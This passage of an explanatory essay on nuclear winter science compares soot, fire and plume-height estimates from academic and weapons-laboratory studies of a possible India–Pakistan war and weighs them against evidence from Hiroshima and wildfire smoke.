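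A second American weapons laboratory has since weakened the case for mild cooling, even after the smaller war. A team led by Benjamin Wagman at Lawrence Livermore simulated the same hundred bombs in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), using a weather model for the plumes and a climate model for the rest. According to the news site ZME Science, the planet cooled by 1 to 1.5°C when the fires burned in dense cities, and hardly at all when they burned in suburbs. Scouras and colleagues add that the climate changes were larger than those Los Alamos found, but did not last as long as those Mills and colleagues found. Livermore's suburban result is close to the Los Alamos one, so the mild result may reflect the choice of suburban fires more than the effects of nuclear war in general.

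### The case for withholding a verdict

Reisner himself told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that the climate impact of a nuclear exchange was still unresolved. In its 2019 reply, the Los Alamos team likewise called for more work before anyone makes a meaningful estimate of the probability of nuclear winter.

The National Academies report of June 2025 is the fullest statement of this position. Its four scenarios, of 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, are meant as starting points for future modellers. The committee followed studies from 1975 and 1985 in assuming that a country would hold back about half its warheads in case it had to face another enemy. It criticised earlier work for using arsenals far larger than today's, and asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that runs the weapons laboratories, to gather experts to draw up a realistic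 mix of urban and other targets.

The National Academies committee argued for caution because, in its view, uncertainty can only grow along the chain of events from the choice of targets to the harvest. Nobody knows which targets a government would choose, and therefore what would burn, and every later step adds its own uncertainty. In its conclusion, the committee called climate simulation relatively robust but had much less confidence in models of fire, ecosystems and human behaviour. It noted that the areas where policymakers most need answers are also the most uncertain.

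The case for uncertainty is strong, but the exact amount of soot matters less once there is enough to block most of the sunlight. The case is therefore stronger for a war between India and Pakistan than for a war that put 100 Tg or more of soot into the stratosphere. It is still uncertain whether any war would do that.

The committee ran no models and did not connect any of its scenarios to an outcome. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout. Its refusal to give a verdict is therefore not evidence against the severe forecasts or for the mild ones. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the studies the committee reviewed largely agree that the planet would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper air. Their results differ on whether that much soot would get there.

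To narrow the gap, the committee proposed a set of model intercomparison projects. In these projects, several research groups give their models the same inputs, so any difference in the results must come from the models. Climate scientists already use this method widely to study global warming. The committee wanted to apply it at each step, from weapons to fires to climate to crops. Researchers would first find a lower and an upper bound for one step, then give those bounds to the next group as fixed inputs. That would keep an error in the fire models from distorting a comparison of climate models.

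Comparing fire models looks most urgent, because separate climate models already give a cooling of about a degree from 5 Tg of soot, while fire simulations differ on whether the soot would rise above the weather. But the committee warned that current fire models represent cities poorly, and comparing them might only confirm this unless somebody also collects better data on real fires.

Research on possible wars also has gaps. When Scouras and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of no study of a war between nuclear powers other than the United States and Russia or India and Pakistan. They wanted simulations of wars between the United States and China and on the Korean peninsula. The Exeter simulation of a war on Ukraine's border has since added one case.

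Even leading supporters of the severe forecasts accept part of this argument. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture Toon was due to give at Stanford in October 2026, describes deaths from environmental change as difficult to predict. It lists much the same uncertain steps as the committee did, from likely targets to the response of crops.

People who agree that the science is unsettled still draw opposite conclusions about policy. In the 1980s, many critics of the nuclear winter theory said the science was too immature to justify changing nuclear strategy. Hess argues that with millions of lives at stake, governments should assume the worst case until researchers rule it out. Both conclusions depend on how much a government is willing to risk, not just on the scientific uncertainty.

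### The United Nations panel

The next large assessment is due in 2027 from an independent scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in December 2024. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists 21 experts serving in a personal capacity. They will cover the days, weeks and decades after a war, and their subjects range from atmospheric science to economics. Unlike the American committee, they must also consider radiation.

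This is the UN's first study of the subject since 1988, according to Ross. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and the United States and the Nordic countries abstained. Participants at the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, heard that the Nordic governments abstained because they feared opponents could use such work against NATO's policy of nuclear deterrence. The panel was still at work in November 2026, when Pugwash published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The panel's report may narrow the range of estimates, but the General Assembly also asked it to identify areas for future research, so the panel need not reach a verdict.

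### Money, motives and access to code

Each side has accused the other of letting politics shape its science. In the 1980s Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Sagan had given his critics some grounds for this by arguing that the world's arsenals should be cut below a threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, under which he thought a nuclear winter could not happen. Later papers by Robock, Toon and Mills also ended with calls to abolish nuclear weapons. Critics say people who want disarmament have a reason to prefer frightening results.

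Ross, a historian writing in a magazine published by the Arms Control Association, makes the reverse charge. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons and benefit from spending on them. A climate disaster that also harmed the attacker would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating, so the laboratories have a reason to prefer mild results. As evidence of their attitude, he cites Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists should be very even-handed. Ross takes this as a preference for moderate estimates, but one unscripted answer is weak evidence for that, and Dubey may have meant only that scientists should be even-handed.

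Funding sources don't match results as closely as either accusation implies. Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins laboratory with close ties to the US military, traced the funding. In the 1980s the Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Agency funded studies of nuclear winter, including some with severe results. National Science Foundation grants supported the first studies of the 2000s. Later money came from Open Philanthropy, a Swiss government disarmament task force and a Swedish group of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration funded both the Los Alamos and the Livermore work, which produced different results.

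Limited openness is a more practical problem. Ross complains that the weapons laboratories do not collaborate with university scientists, who learn about the laboratories' work only from talks and publications. Yet Reisner gave a seminar at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in November 2019 and, as Hess records, asked other scientists to help reduce the uncertainties. Outsiders can run the climate model that both sides used. The fire simulation is harder to repeat because 40 minutes of simulated burning took 5,000 processors about 96 hours, and the code comes from Los Alamos. The National Academies committee also needed classified information to evaluate models of the smoke source, so outsiders cannot fully check that part of its work.

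Scientists' motives may influence which assumptions they choose, but they can't show how high the smoke would rise, and other scientists can test the assumptions without knowing the motives. The Los Alamos team did this by putting the Mills soot distribution into their own model, which produced the same strong cooling. The team simulated a fire in an Atlanta suburb because a weapons laboratory did not want to name a foreign target, so the institution's position directly affected the physics. Whatever the team's motives, correcting that choice would require someone to measure what there is to burn in Karachi or Mumbai and simulate the fire again.

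## How much smoke burning cities would make

Estimates of what would burn in Karachi or Mumbai rest mainly on how many people live there. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, could find no detailed study of burnable material in the megacities of poorer countries, so they assumed that it rises in step with population. The 5 Tg of soot in most simulations of a war between India and Pakistan goes back to their calculation:

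**soot left after early rain = people in the burned area × fuel per person × share burned × soot per kilogram of fuel × share that rain leaves in the air**

### From a head count to 5 Tg

Toon and colleagues modelled a war in which each country had 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, aimed at the most crowded places. The targets were at least 6 kilometres apart, so several bombs could fall on one large city. They assumed each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima.

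For the fuel, they started from an inventory of the developed world around 1980. It came to about 11,400 Tg for 1.1 billion people, or roughly 11 tonnes each. A separate survey of American cities implied between 8.7 and 17 tonnes, depending on how many people lived in the surveyed zones. The soot from each kilogram depends on the material:

| Material | Share of fuel | Soot per kg of the material | Contribution to each kg of mixed fuel |
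|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 83% | 10 g | 8.3 g |
| Petroleum products | 10% | 60 g | 6.0 g |
| Plastics | 4% | 80 g | 3.2 g |
| Asphalt roofing | 3% | 100 g | 3.0 g |
| All fuel | 100% | | about 20 g |

Wood makes up five-sixths of the fuel but supplies only two-fifths of the soot. Toon and colleagues assumed that everything in the burned area would burn and that rain would quickly remove a fifth of the soot, which leaves about 16 grams per kilogram. The 50 Indian targets hold an average of 350 kilograms of fuel per square metre of ground, so:

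50 × 13 km² × 350 kg/m² × 0.016 ≈ 3.6 × 10^9 kg, or 3.6 Tg of soot.

The 50 Pakistani targets add 2.9 Tg, for a total of about 6.5 Tg. This total assumes that people in India and Pakistan have as much burnable property per person as people in the rich world did in 1980. Toon and colleagues compared car ownership, household waste and the use of wood and paper, and thought about half as much was more likely. Hess describes the halving as part of Toon and colleagues' estimate, but their totals for each country don't include it. Halving the total gives a little over 3 Tg. Climate modellers adopted 5 Tg, which is between the two figures.

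### Larger wars

Toon et al. (2019) estimated the soot from a bigger war in South Asia. According to Hess, India uses 100 weapons against cities in this scenario and Pakistan uses 150, and the fires send 16 to 36 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere. Robock, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *How an India-Pakistan nuclear war could start*, considered yields of 15, 50 and 100 kilotons for such a war. At the 2007 rate of about 0.065 Tg per 15-kiloton bomb, 250 bombs would produce about 16 Tg, so the larger number of bombs explains most of the rise from 5 to 16 Tg.

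The scenario is also rather large. It supposed that the two countries might have 400 to 500 warheads by 2025, but they had about 360 at the start of 2026. Toon et al. themselves estimate from Pakistan's 1998 tests that its existing weapons yield only 5 to 12 kilotons. Since burned area grows roughly in proportion to yield, a 5-kiloton bomb would burn about a third of the area that burned at Hiroshima.

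In 2007, climate modellers were already using 150 Tg of soot for a war between the United States and Russia. Later studies support that figure by citing Toon and colleagues' 2008 estimate of 180 Tg from 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each. Toon's team again assumed 11 tonnes of fuel per person, plus 8 kilograms per square metre of ground regardless of population. The average warhead in this estimate produces about 0.04 Tg of soot, less than a 15-kiloton bomb on an Indian city, despite being nearly seven times as powerful. This is because a large warhead burns far into the suburbs, and there are too few crowded city centres for 4,400 targets.

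If each kilogram of fuel again leaves 16 grams of soot, producing 180 Tg of soot requires burning about 11,000 Tg of fuel, nearly everything in the 1980 inventory of the developed world. Cities have grown since then, and the same scenario has 770 million casualties, so its fires evidently cover land where hundreds of millions of people live. The scenario is still a war aimed at burning cities on a scale close to the maximum, and it uses more warheads than all the nuclear powers together now keep on missiles and at aircraft bases.

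The National Academies committee's largest proposed scenario has 2,000 warheads. At 0.04 Tg each, they would produce about 80 Tg of soot, enough to cut direct sunlight to about 38% of normal by the simple calculation used earlier. The real amount could be much lower, because many warheads would be aimed at silos and bases rather than cities. Changing the targets might therefore remove the danger of severe cold, while halving the number of warheads would not by itself do so.

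### What there is to burn

Population is a rough guide to how much fuel a city contains. The National Academies committee cites a study of Washington, DC, in which the fuel per person ranged from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes across ten kinds of land use. Averages also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary, so two very different figures could both be right. One survey of American cities found 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre over whole urban areas, while Toon and colleagues calculated an average of 120 for the 50 most crowded American targets.

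For South Asia, the committee lists a few surveys of individual buildings by fire-safety engineers. Homes in Kanpur, India, held an average of 30 kilograms of combustible material per square metre of floor, offices there held 19, and offices in Islamabad held 32. These figures are for floor space, so a tall building holds more above each square metre of ground. At 30 kilograms per floor, buildings would need to be about 12 storeys high and cover all the ground, streets included, to reach the 350 kilograms per square metre that Toon and colleagues assumed for Indian targets. Even the halved figure would require six storeys. The surveys leave out vehicles, factories and fuel depots, and the ones in Kanpur date from the early 1990s, but they still suggest that 350 kilograms is too high.

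The share of fuel that burns is just as uncertain. Toon and colleagues acknowledged that assuming all of it burns gives an upper limit, and two older studies in the committee's review assumed half. The 2019 estimate by Toon et al. assumed that all the fuel burns in a firestorm and half burns in a fire that advances as a moving front.

Their 20 grams of soot per kilogram is high compared with most measurements. The committee cites a review that recommends 7.68 grams for burning buildings, while forest fires give about 0.5. Burning oil gives far more, so a refinery or a fuel depot could raise the average for its district. Nobody has measured the soot from a burning city centre, and most of the data on buildings come from experimental fires in enclosed spaces, with results that vary widely.

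These doubts compound. Starting from the 6.5 Tg for a hundred bombs, halve the fuel, halve the share that burns and use the measured soot factor for buildings:

6.5 Tg × 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.68 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.6 Tg.

Using the top of the range for fuel per person (15 tonnes) instead raises the estimate from 6.5 Tg to about 9 Tg. The usual 5 Tg is therefore well inside the plausible range, though the range extends further below it than above.

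### Why Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not

The Hiroshima bomb exploded at 8:15 a.m. with a force of about 15 kilotons. Fires were widespread within half an hour, and from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. a violent mass fire drew in strong winds. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, at about 21 kilotons, but no firestorm followed.

The most likely reason Nagasaki had no firestorm is its hills, which shielded parts of the city from the flash and the blast. Hiroshima was flat and dry, so fires could start over a wide area at once. Hess calls the uneven terrain only the probable cause, and two cities are too few to separate its effect from those of weather and fuel. But Nagasaki shows that a nuclear explosion over a city does not always cause a firestorm, even with a larger bomb than Hiroshima's.

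Researchers have drawn up four conditions for a firestorm from the fires of the Second World War:

- at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre
- at least half the buildings on fire at the same time
- wind below 3.6 metres per second
- a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres

The firestorm threshold of 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre is uncertain. According to the National Academies committee, it comes from a single estimate for Hiroshima of 39 kilograms per square metre, the lowest for any known firestorm. Toon and colleagues assumed 160 when they calculated the heat of the same fire. If they were right, Hiroshima doesn't show that 40 is enough for a firestorm. Estimates for Hamburg, which had a firestorm in 1943, range from 120 to 470, but one simulation of that fire used only about 26.

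The committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions to its targets. Most studies assume that every explosion causes a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely. But according to the committee, Toon et al. argued in 2019 that firestorms and moving fires might burn similar amounts of fuel and lift smoke to similar heights. If so, it would matter less whether a firestorm formed.

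### The argument over the Atlanta suburb

Hess, who compared the two camps, traced their disagreement to the source of the soot:

| | Toon and colleagues | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The 50 most crowded areas in each country | An Atlanta suburb, standing in for every target |
| Area | 13 km² burned | 100 km² simulated |
| Fuel per square metre | 350 kg in India, 280 kg in Pakistan (averages) | 1.4 kg near the explosion, 9.1 kg over the whole square |
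| Share burned | All | Calculated by the fire model |
| Soot per kg burned | About 20 g | All the carbon |
| Soot from 100 bombs | 5 Tg, as later modellers used it | 3.7 Tg |

Robock, Toon and Bardeen calculated the Los Alamos fuel loads in the table for their 2019 objection. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* records that the simulated district was around the East Lake country club. The district held less than a tenth as much fuel per square metre as any of the hundred targets in India and Pakistan. The three critics concluded that the simulation was no guide to a war in South Asia.

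The Los Alamos team answered with two new simulations. Raising the fuel from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre roughly doubled the soot. Raising it to 720, near the top of the range that Toon and colleagues had calculated for South Asian targets, increased the soot only about sixfold. Most of the extra fuel made little difference because the simulated fire used up oxygen faster than the surrounding air could replace it. The team described the second fire as a firestorm. In the *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, they also rejected a complaint about high winds, because their surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the upper limit for a firestorm.

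The reruns answer the narrow objection about fuel, but the two soot totals, 3.7 Tg from Los Alamos and 5 Tg from Toon, are close only because Los Alamos burned far less fuel and made far more soot from each kilogram. The Los Alamos simulation converted all the burned carbon into soot, which the National Academies committee equates to 1,000 grams per kilogram of fuel. At that rate, the hundred fires burned only about 3.7 Tg of fuel, or about 8 Tg if the fuel was a little less than half carbon, as wood is. Toon's fires have to burn about 310 Tg, some 40 to 85 times as much, to make 5 Tg of soot at 16 grams per kilogram. With Toon's 20 grams per kilogram, the original Los Alamos fires would have produced less than 0.2 Tg of soot.

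A shortage of oxygen might only delay the soot rather than limit it, and the Los Alamos simulation covered just 40 minutes of fire. At Hiroshima the most violent burning began nearly three hours after the explosion, and at Hamburg the fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing. The simulation therefore leaves out the period when the wartime fires were fiercest, which is the best reason to doubt its soot total. The Los Alamos team replied that paper and other thin materials burn first and send up most of the soot that can climb high, while furniture and other thick fuels burn or smoulder for longer but with less lift. The simulation also lit the whole area at once, so its fire would naturally peak earlier than one that grew from scattered outbreaks. Neither side has settled the question by simulating a dense city for several hours with clouds included.

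### A second laboratory varies the fuel

The Livermore study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, tested the effect of fuel more directly by simulating the plumes with different amounts of fuel and in different weather.

When 10 kilograms of fuel burned on each square metre, the soot stayed in the troposphere and soon disappeared, without affecting the average global climate. When 160 kilograms burned on each square metre and all hundred fires resembled the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. It reduced sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

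A global effect therefore begins somewhere between 10 and 160 kilograms burned per square metre. The lower figure is close to the fuel load of the Atlanta suburb, and the upper one is about what Toon and colleagues would get for South Asian targets after halving the fuel for poorer countries. The estimate for Hiroshima, 39 kilograms, falls in between. A crowded district of five-storey homes covering half the ground would too, with about 75 kilograms per square metre if its floors held the 30 kilograms per square metre found in Kanpur.

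The Livermore figures also count only the fuel that burns, not all the fuel present. If half of a district's fuel burns, the district needs to hold 320 kilograms per square metre to match the case that produced cooling. Livermore's result supports Robock's side on the physics, because fierce enough fires do change the climate in a weapons laboratory's model. It does not establish that Indian and Pakistani cities would burn that fiercely.

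### Concrete, rubble and plastics

A Los Alamos team argued that modern concrete cities would not sustain a firestorm. Concrete doesn't burn, and the blast would bury much of the buildings' contents under rubble, where a fire soon runs short of oxygen and smoulders. They argued that this would leave a ring of flames around a smouldering centre, which cannot sustain a firestorm. Hiroshima did have a firestorm, but it was largely built of wood. Hamburg, which also had one, had plenty of fuel too, and conventional bombs had reduced less of the city to rubble than a nuclear blast would.

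The argument holds for the walls, but much of the fuel is inside them. Toon and colleagues pointed out that Indian offices hold about as much burnable material per floor as British ones. In the Kanpur offices, furniture, paper and other movable contents made up 88% of the burnable material. Whether these contents burn depends on how buildings fail. According to figures in the National Academies report, concrete-block walls give way at a blast pressure of 12 to 20 kilopascals and wooden houses collapse at about 34, while reinforced concrete suffers severe damage only at 41 to 62. So at some distance from the explosion, a concrete frame could still be standing with its walls blown out and its contents open to the air. Closer in, the Los Alamos picture is more plausible. An older weapons manual cited in the report estimates that rubble could reduce the early fire by up to 30 to 40% in some cases.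 Nobody knows how rubble would affect the later spread, since broken fuel lines and smouldering debris could also restart fires.

Modern cities also contain more plastic, which produces much more soot than wood when it burns. American plastic use per person doubled between 1980 and 1995, and Toon and colleagues calculated that doubling the plastic would raise their soot factor from 16 to 18 grams. The increase could be larger in some buildings, such as the Islamabad offices, where plastics made up less than 30% of the fuel. At that upper limit, with wood as the rest, the fuel would produce about 31 grams of soot per kilogram before rain removed any, 50% more than the 1980 mixture. A concrete city might therefore burn less of its fuel than Hiroshima did but produce more soot per kilogram burned.

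The committee found that researchers know far less about fuel in cities than in forests. They lack good figures for factories, shops and vehicles, for the effect of roads and other bare ground, and for how all of these vary between countries. Data from old fires are a doubtful substitute, because building materials, furniture and fire codes have changed since the 1940s. The fire model in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, for example, offers 13 kinds of fuel, all vegetation, and the densest is logging debris at 13 kilograms per square metre.

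The committee asked the National Nuclear Security Administration to coordinate the mapping of urban fuel, and called for field measurements of emissions from fires in cities and suburbs. For the dispute over how much smoke a war between India and Pakistan would make, the most useful survey would measure the fuel per square metre in the likely target districts and estimate how much of it would stay exposed after the blast.

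## Whether the smoke would reach the stratosphere and stay

How much of the soot would last depends on how high it goes, so even a complete survey of urban fuel would not be enough to predict it. The National Academies committee cites global simulations of wildfire smoke in which the starting height was the biggest influence on how far the smoke rose and how long it lasted.

### How a plume climbs

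Hot air rises because it is lighter than the air around it, and it stops when the two are equally warm. Rising air expands, which cools it by about 10°C per kilometre if no water condenses in it. The surrounding air cools with height by only about 6°C per kilometre, so a dry plume loses about 4°C of its extra warmth with every kilometre it climbs.

In the tropics the stratosphere starts at a height of roughly 15 kilometres. A plume that leaves the turbulent lowest kilometre of the atmosphere has 14 kilometres still to go:

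14 km × 4°C/km = 56°C.

One kilometre above the fire, the air would have to be almost 60°C warmer than its surroundings. That is the best case, because a real plume also draws in cool air from the sides. A wide plume loses less heat this way than a narrow one. In laboratory experiments, mixing wears down the temperature difference over a distance, L, of about five times the plume's radius. The excess warmth needed is then

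4°C/km × L × (e^(14 km ÷ L) − 1).

| Radius of the plume | L | Excess warmth needed at 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 50 km | about 65°C |
| 2 km | 10 km | about 120°C |
| 1 km | 5 km | about 310°C |

A Hiroshima-sized bomb would burn a circle about 2 kilometres in radius. In simulations, large circular fires that release 50 kilowatts per square metre warm the air one kilometre above them by only 20 to 25°C. For comparison, estimates for the real firestorms are about 20 kilowatts per square metre at Hiroshima and 70 at Hamburg. Doubling the simulated heat release to 100 kilowatts raises the warming to only about 30°C. Bigger fires don't make the air above them much hotter because they also pull in stronger winds, which carry the heat away. In dry air, smoke from a burning city would therefore stop well short of the tropical stratosphere. Even a fire 10 kilometres in radius, burning at 100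 kilowatts per square metre, would warm the air only about half as much as needed for smoke to get there.

### The heat in the water vapour

Ordinary thunderstorms reach the same height with an initial advantage of a degree or two at most. They get the rest of their heat from water vapour, which releases heat when it condenses into cloud. Each gram that condenses warms a kilogram of air by about 2.5°C. At 27°C and 70% humidity, a kilogram of air holds about 16 grams of vapour, so condensing all of it would add

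16 × 2.5°C = 40°C.

That is more than the fire itself contributes at a height of one kilometre. In humid weather, a city fire acts partly as a trigger by lifting moist air to the level where clouds form.

The Los Alamos fire simulation used dry air. A simulated fire of about the same size and strength sends its soot up only about 5 kilometres in dry air, but at 70% humidity the soot reaches 12 kilometres, where the stratosphere begins in this setup. Any humidity above 50% lifts the soot that high, and the plume behaves like a dry one only at 20% or less. The Livermore team found a similar effect. When they left out the heat released by condensation in one of their simulations, the soot settled at about 8 kilometres instead of 15.

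Leaving out moisture is a more serious problem for the Los Alamos result than the shortage of fuel, because a dry simulation would keep the soot low in the atmosphere even if the fire were much fiercer. But a moist version of the study would not necessarily have produced a nuclear winter. Los Alamos never published the heat output of its fire, so the comparison relies on an estimate of 40 kilowatts per square metre, based on 9.1 kilograms of fuel per square metre burning over about an hour. The simulated soot was also a passive tracer, which rain could not remove.

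Moist air does not carry smoke to the stratosphere if the fire is weak. Livermore's weakest fires burned in moist air with about as much fuel as the Atlanta suburb, yet their plumes reached only 2 to 4 kilometres, probably in part because they released about 10 kilowatts per square metre rather than 40. How fast a city burns may therefore matter as much as how much fuel it contains.

The 16 simulations in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* varied the weather, with winds of 0.5 to 7.5 metres per second and humidity from zero to 75%. The fires were circles 2 and 4 kilometres in radius, representing bombs of 15 and 100 kilotons. Moisture had the largest effect on how high the smoke rose. Faster wind and a stable layer of air near the ground both kept it lower. None of the fires became a firestorm, and they burned logging debris, so they are a better guide to forest fires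 than to cities.

Work on real wildfires also shows that moisture matters. According to the Department of Energy's *Modeling Storm Clouds Caused by Extreme Wildfires*, a global model can now reproduce the thunderclouds that form above large fires. When the researchers removed or simplified the fire's heat, the rise of the plume, or the lifting of moist air from near the ground, the clouds became much weaker or did not form.

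The season of a war in South Asia could therefore greatly affect how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. Monsoon air would lift smoke much better than the dry air of winter, though it would also bring more rain to wash the smoke out.

### What the crew of the Enola Gay could see

Nobody measured the height of the smoke from the Hiroshima firestorm at the time. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2026) explains in *The clouds of Hiroshima* that there are few American photographs because the crews concentrated on flying the mission. In 2026 a team led by David Romps, an atmospheric scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a minimum height from the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes their method.

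Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, the navigator, Theodore Van Kirk, wrote "CLOUD GONE". The aircraft was then 750 to 764 kilometres from Hiroshima, at an altitude of 7,440 metres. A military memorandum recorded that haze, not the curvature of the Earth, had hidden the cloud from the crew. If so, the top of the cloud was still above the horizon when they lost sight of it, so the cloud must have been very tall.

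Simple geometry gives an idea of how tall. With an Earth radius of 6,371 kilometres, the horizon for someone 7.44 kilometres up is

√(2 × 6,371 × 7.44) ≈ 308 km away.

Taking the distance to Hiroshima as 757 kilometres, the city lay another 449 kilometres beyond the horizon. To be visible over that stretch, the cloud had to reach

449² ÷ (2 × 6,371) ≈ 15.8 km.

This estimate is too high, because the atmosphere bends light slightly downward and lets an observer see a little way around the Earth's curve. Surveyors often allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a sixth larger than it is, which lowers the estimate to about 12 kilometres. Romps and his colleagues instead calculated the bending from three reconstructions of the weather that day. They ran 100,000 simulations to allow for errors in the aircraft's position, its altitude and the state of the atmosphere, and concluded with 95%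 confidence that the cloud was at least 11.3 kilometres high.

The result depends heavily on when the crew last saw the cloud. In the transcript published as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hiroshima Log of the Enola Gay*, the last position before the entry is from 10:41, eleven minutes earlier, when the aircraft was about 680 kilometres from the city. The surveyors' rule gives a height of about 8 kilometres for that distance. If the cloud disappeared some minutes before Van Kirk noted it, the minimum would be well below 11.3 kilometres.

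It is also unclear which cloud the crew saw. Romps's team takes it to be smoke from the firestorm, but the museum's editors describe it as the mushroom cloud. The time of the entry fits the editors' reading, since 9:52 a.m. in Hiroshima was about an hour before the most violent burning began. The height fits too, because the explosion's own cloud had already risen that far. The Press' *Seen from Aircraft* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper report from three days after the bombing, quotes an airman who watched the smoke reach 40,000 feet, or about 12 kilometres, within minutes. But by 9:52 fires had been widespread for about an hour and were still feeding smoke into the sky, while the mushroom cloud had been thinning and drifting since soon after the explosion.

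If the crew were looking at smoke from the fires, the finding counts against the Los Alamos simulation, in which most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres. It would put the top of the smoke in the layer where Robock, Mills and their colleagues placed the soot at the start of their simulations. The National Academies committee gives a similar estimate of 9 to 12 kilometres for the Hamburg firestorm. But Romps's team places the Hiroshima smoke in the upper troposphere, so sunlight would still have had to lift it into the stratosphere. The sighting also doesn't show how much soot there was. A thin veil at 11 kilometres would give the same minimum height as a dense cloud, and most of the smoke could have been much lower.

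### Wildfire smoke that rose in sunlight

In the 1980s, self-lofting, in which sunlight heats smoke and makes it rise, was only a prediction of computer models. Satellites have since observed it in smoke from two groups of wildfires.

On 12 August 2017, five thunderclouds formed within a few hours over fires in British Columbia and Washington State. In *Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke*, Peterson, Campbell and colleagues (2018) estimated that the clouds put 0.1 to 0.3 Tg of particles into the lower stratosphere, at least ten times the previous record for a single event. The tops of the Canadian clouds reached 11.5 to 12.5 kilometres. The fires burned only about 2 to 5 kilograms of fuel per square metre, less than in the Atlanta suburb, but they covered a far larger area and the weather was ideal, because moist, unstable air from the Pacific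 had moved in above dry air near the ground. Thunderclouds over the same area a day earlier had been smaller.

Fire-made thunderclouds are fairly common, although the Los Alamos team argued in 2019 that they are exceptional. Western North America can have more than 25 strong ones in a season. But most carry little smoke into the stratosphere. Peterson and colleagues estimated that all 26 in the 2013 season together put 0.04 to 0.12 Tg there, probably less than the fires of a single August day in 2017.

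The 2017 smoke then kept climbing. Yu, Toon and colleagues, in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume* (2019), used satellite and balloon measurements to follow it from 12 kilometres to 23 kilometres in two months. It rose because a small part of it was soot. In their model, 0.3 Tg of smoke reached different heights depending on how much soot it contained:

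| Soot as a share of the smoke | Height after two months |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 km |
| 2% | 23 km |
| 5% | 25 km |

Without any heating from soot, the simulated smoke drifted quickly towards the pole, where the air sinks, and left the stratosphere.

Yu and colleagues chose 2% because it gave the best match with the real smoke, so the match alone is weak evidence that the model is right. But 2% also agrees with measurements of smoke from a 2013 fire, and *Light absorption enhancement of black carbon in a pyrocumulonimbus cloud* gives about the same figure for smoke from fire-made thunderclouds in general. (In 1982, Crutzen and Birks had assumed that a quarter of forest smoke was soot.) Temperature measurements provide another check. *Observing the climate impact of large wildfires on stratospheric temperature* reports no warming in the stratosphere from the smoke cloud at first, but the cloud's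 centre was distinctly warmer a week after the fires.

Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose further, climbing from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, according to the National Academies committee. The 2020 paper on the smoke-charged vortex put the total mass of smoke at around 0.4 Tg. It also described a patch about 1,000 kilometres across that held together for more than 13 weeks and rose to an altitude of 35 kilometres. The heated smoke had started to rotate, which slowed its mixing with clean air.

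The two cases are good evidence that smoke can lift itself once it is near the stratosphere, but much weaker evidence that smoke starting lower down can do the same. The smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 was far blacker, but it stayed low.

### How much soot the rain would take

The water that lifts a smoke plume can also remove soot from it. Soot can get inside cloud droplets that grow and fall (rainout), or falling rain can sweep it out of the air below the cloud (washout). In the climate simulations, the share of soot lost to early rain ranged from almost none in ModelE to 78% in the Los Alamos study.

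Those figures are for soot that a fire has already lifted, but rain can remove soot as it rises. Most plume simulations leave this out because they treat smoke as a passive tracer. Fresh soot repels water, so it may pass through the cloud without being rained out, but organic matter from the same fire can coat it and make it easier to wet. Smoke also supplies so many particles for water to condense on that the droplets stay small and are slow to merge into rain.

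The 2017 fires offer a rough test of whether rain removes most of the smoke before it reaches the stratosphere. From the area burned, Peterson and colleagues estimated that the fires produced 0.02 to 0.26 Tg of dry particles in total, while 0.1 to 0.3 Tg reached the stratosphere. These ranges are too wide to show what share survived, and the amount in the stratosphere may include water and particles that formed later. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a loss of nine-tenths or more, unless the fires produced much more than 0.26 Tg.

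Fire-made thunderclouds tend to form high above dry ground and produce little rain, so a burning city under humid air might lose more of its smoke to rain. In August 2026, a NASA team flew an aircraft through smoke about 12 kilometres up, only hours after a wildfire had sent it there. Samples this fresh could help researchers work out how much smoke the cloud had already removed.

### Why the 2017 smoke disappeared early

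Yu and colleagues calculated that the 2017 smoke would have had a lifetime of about 250 days if only winds and mixing had removed it. Its actual lifetime was about 150 days. They attribute the difference to ultraviolet light and ozone, which gradually break down organic matter. About 98% of the smoke was organic. To match the observations, they set the chance of a reaction at one in a million for each collision between ozone and a smoke particle. A chance ten times as high would have cut the lifetime to between 30 and 50 days.

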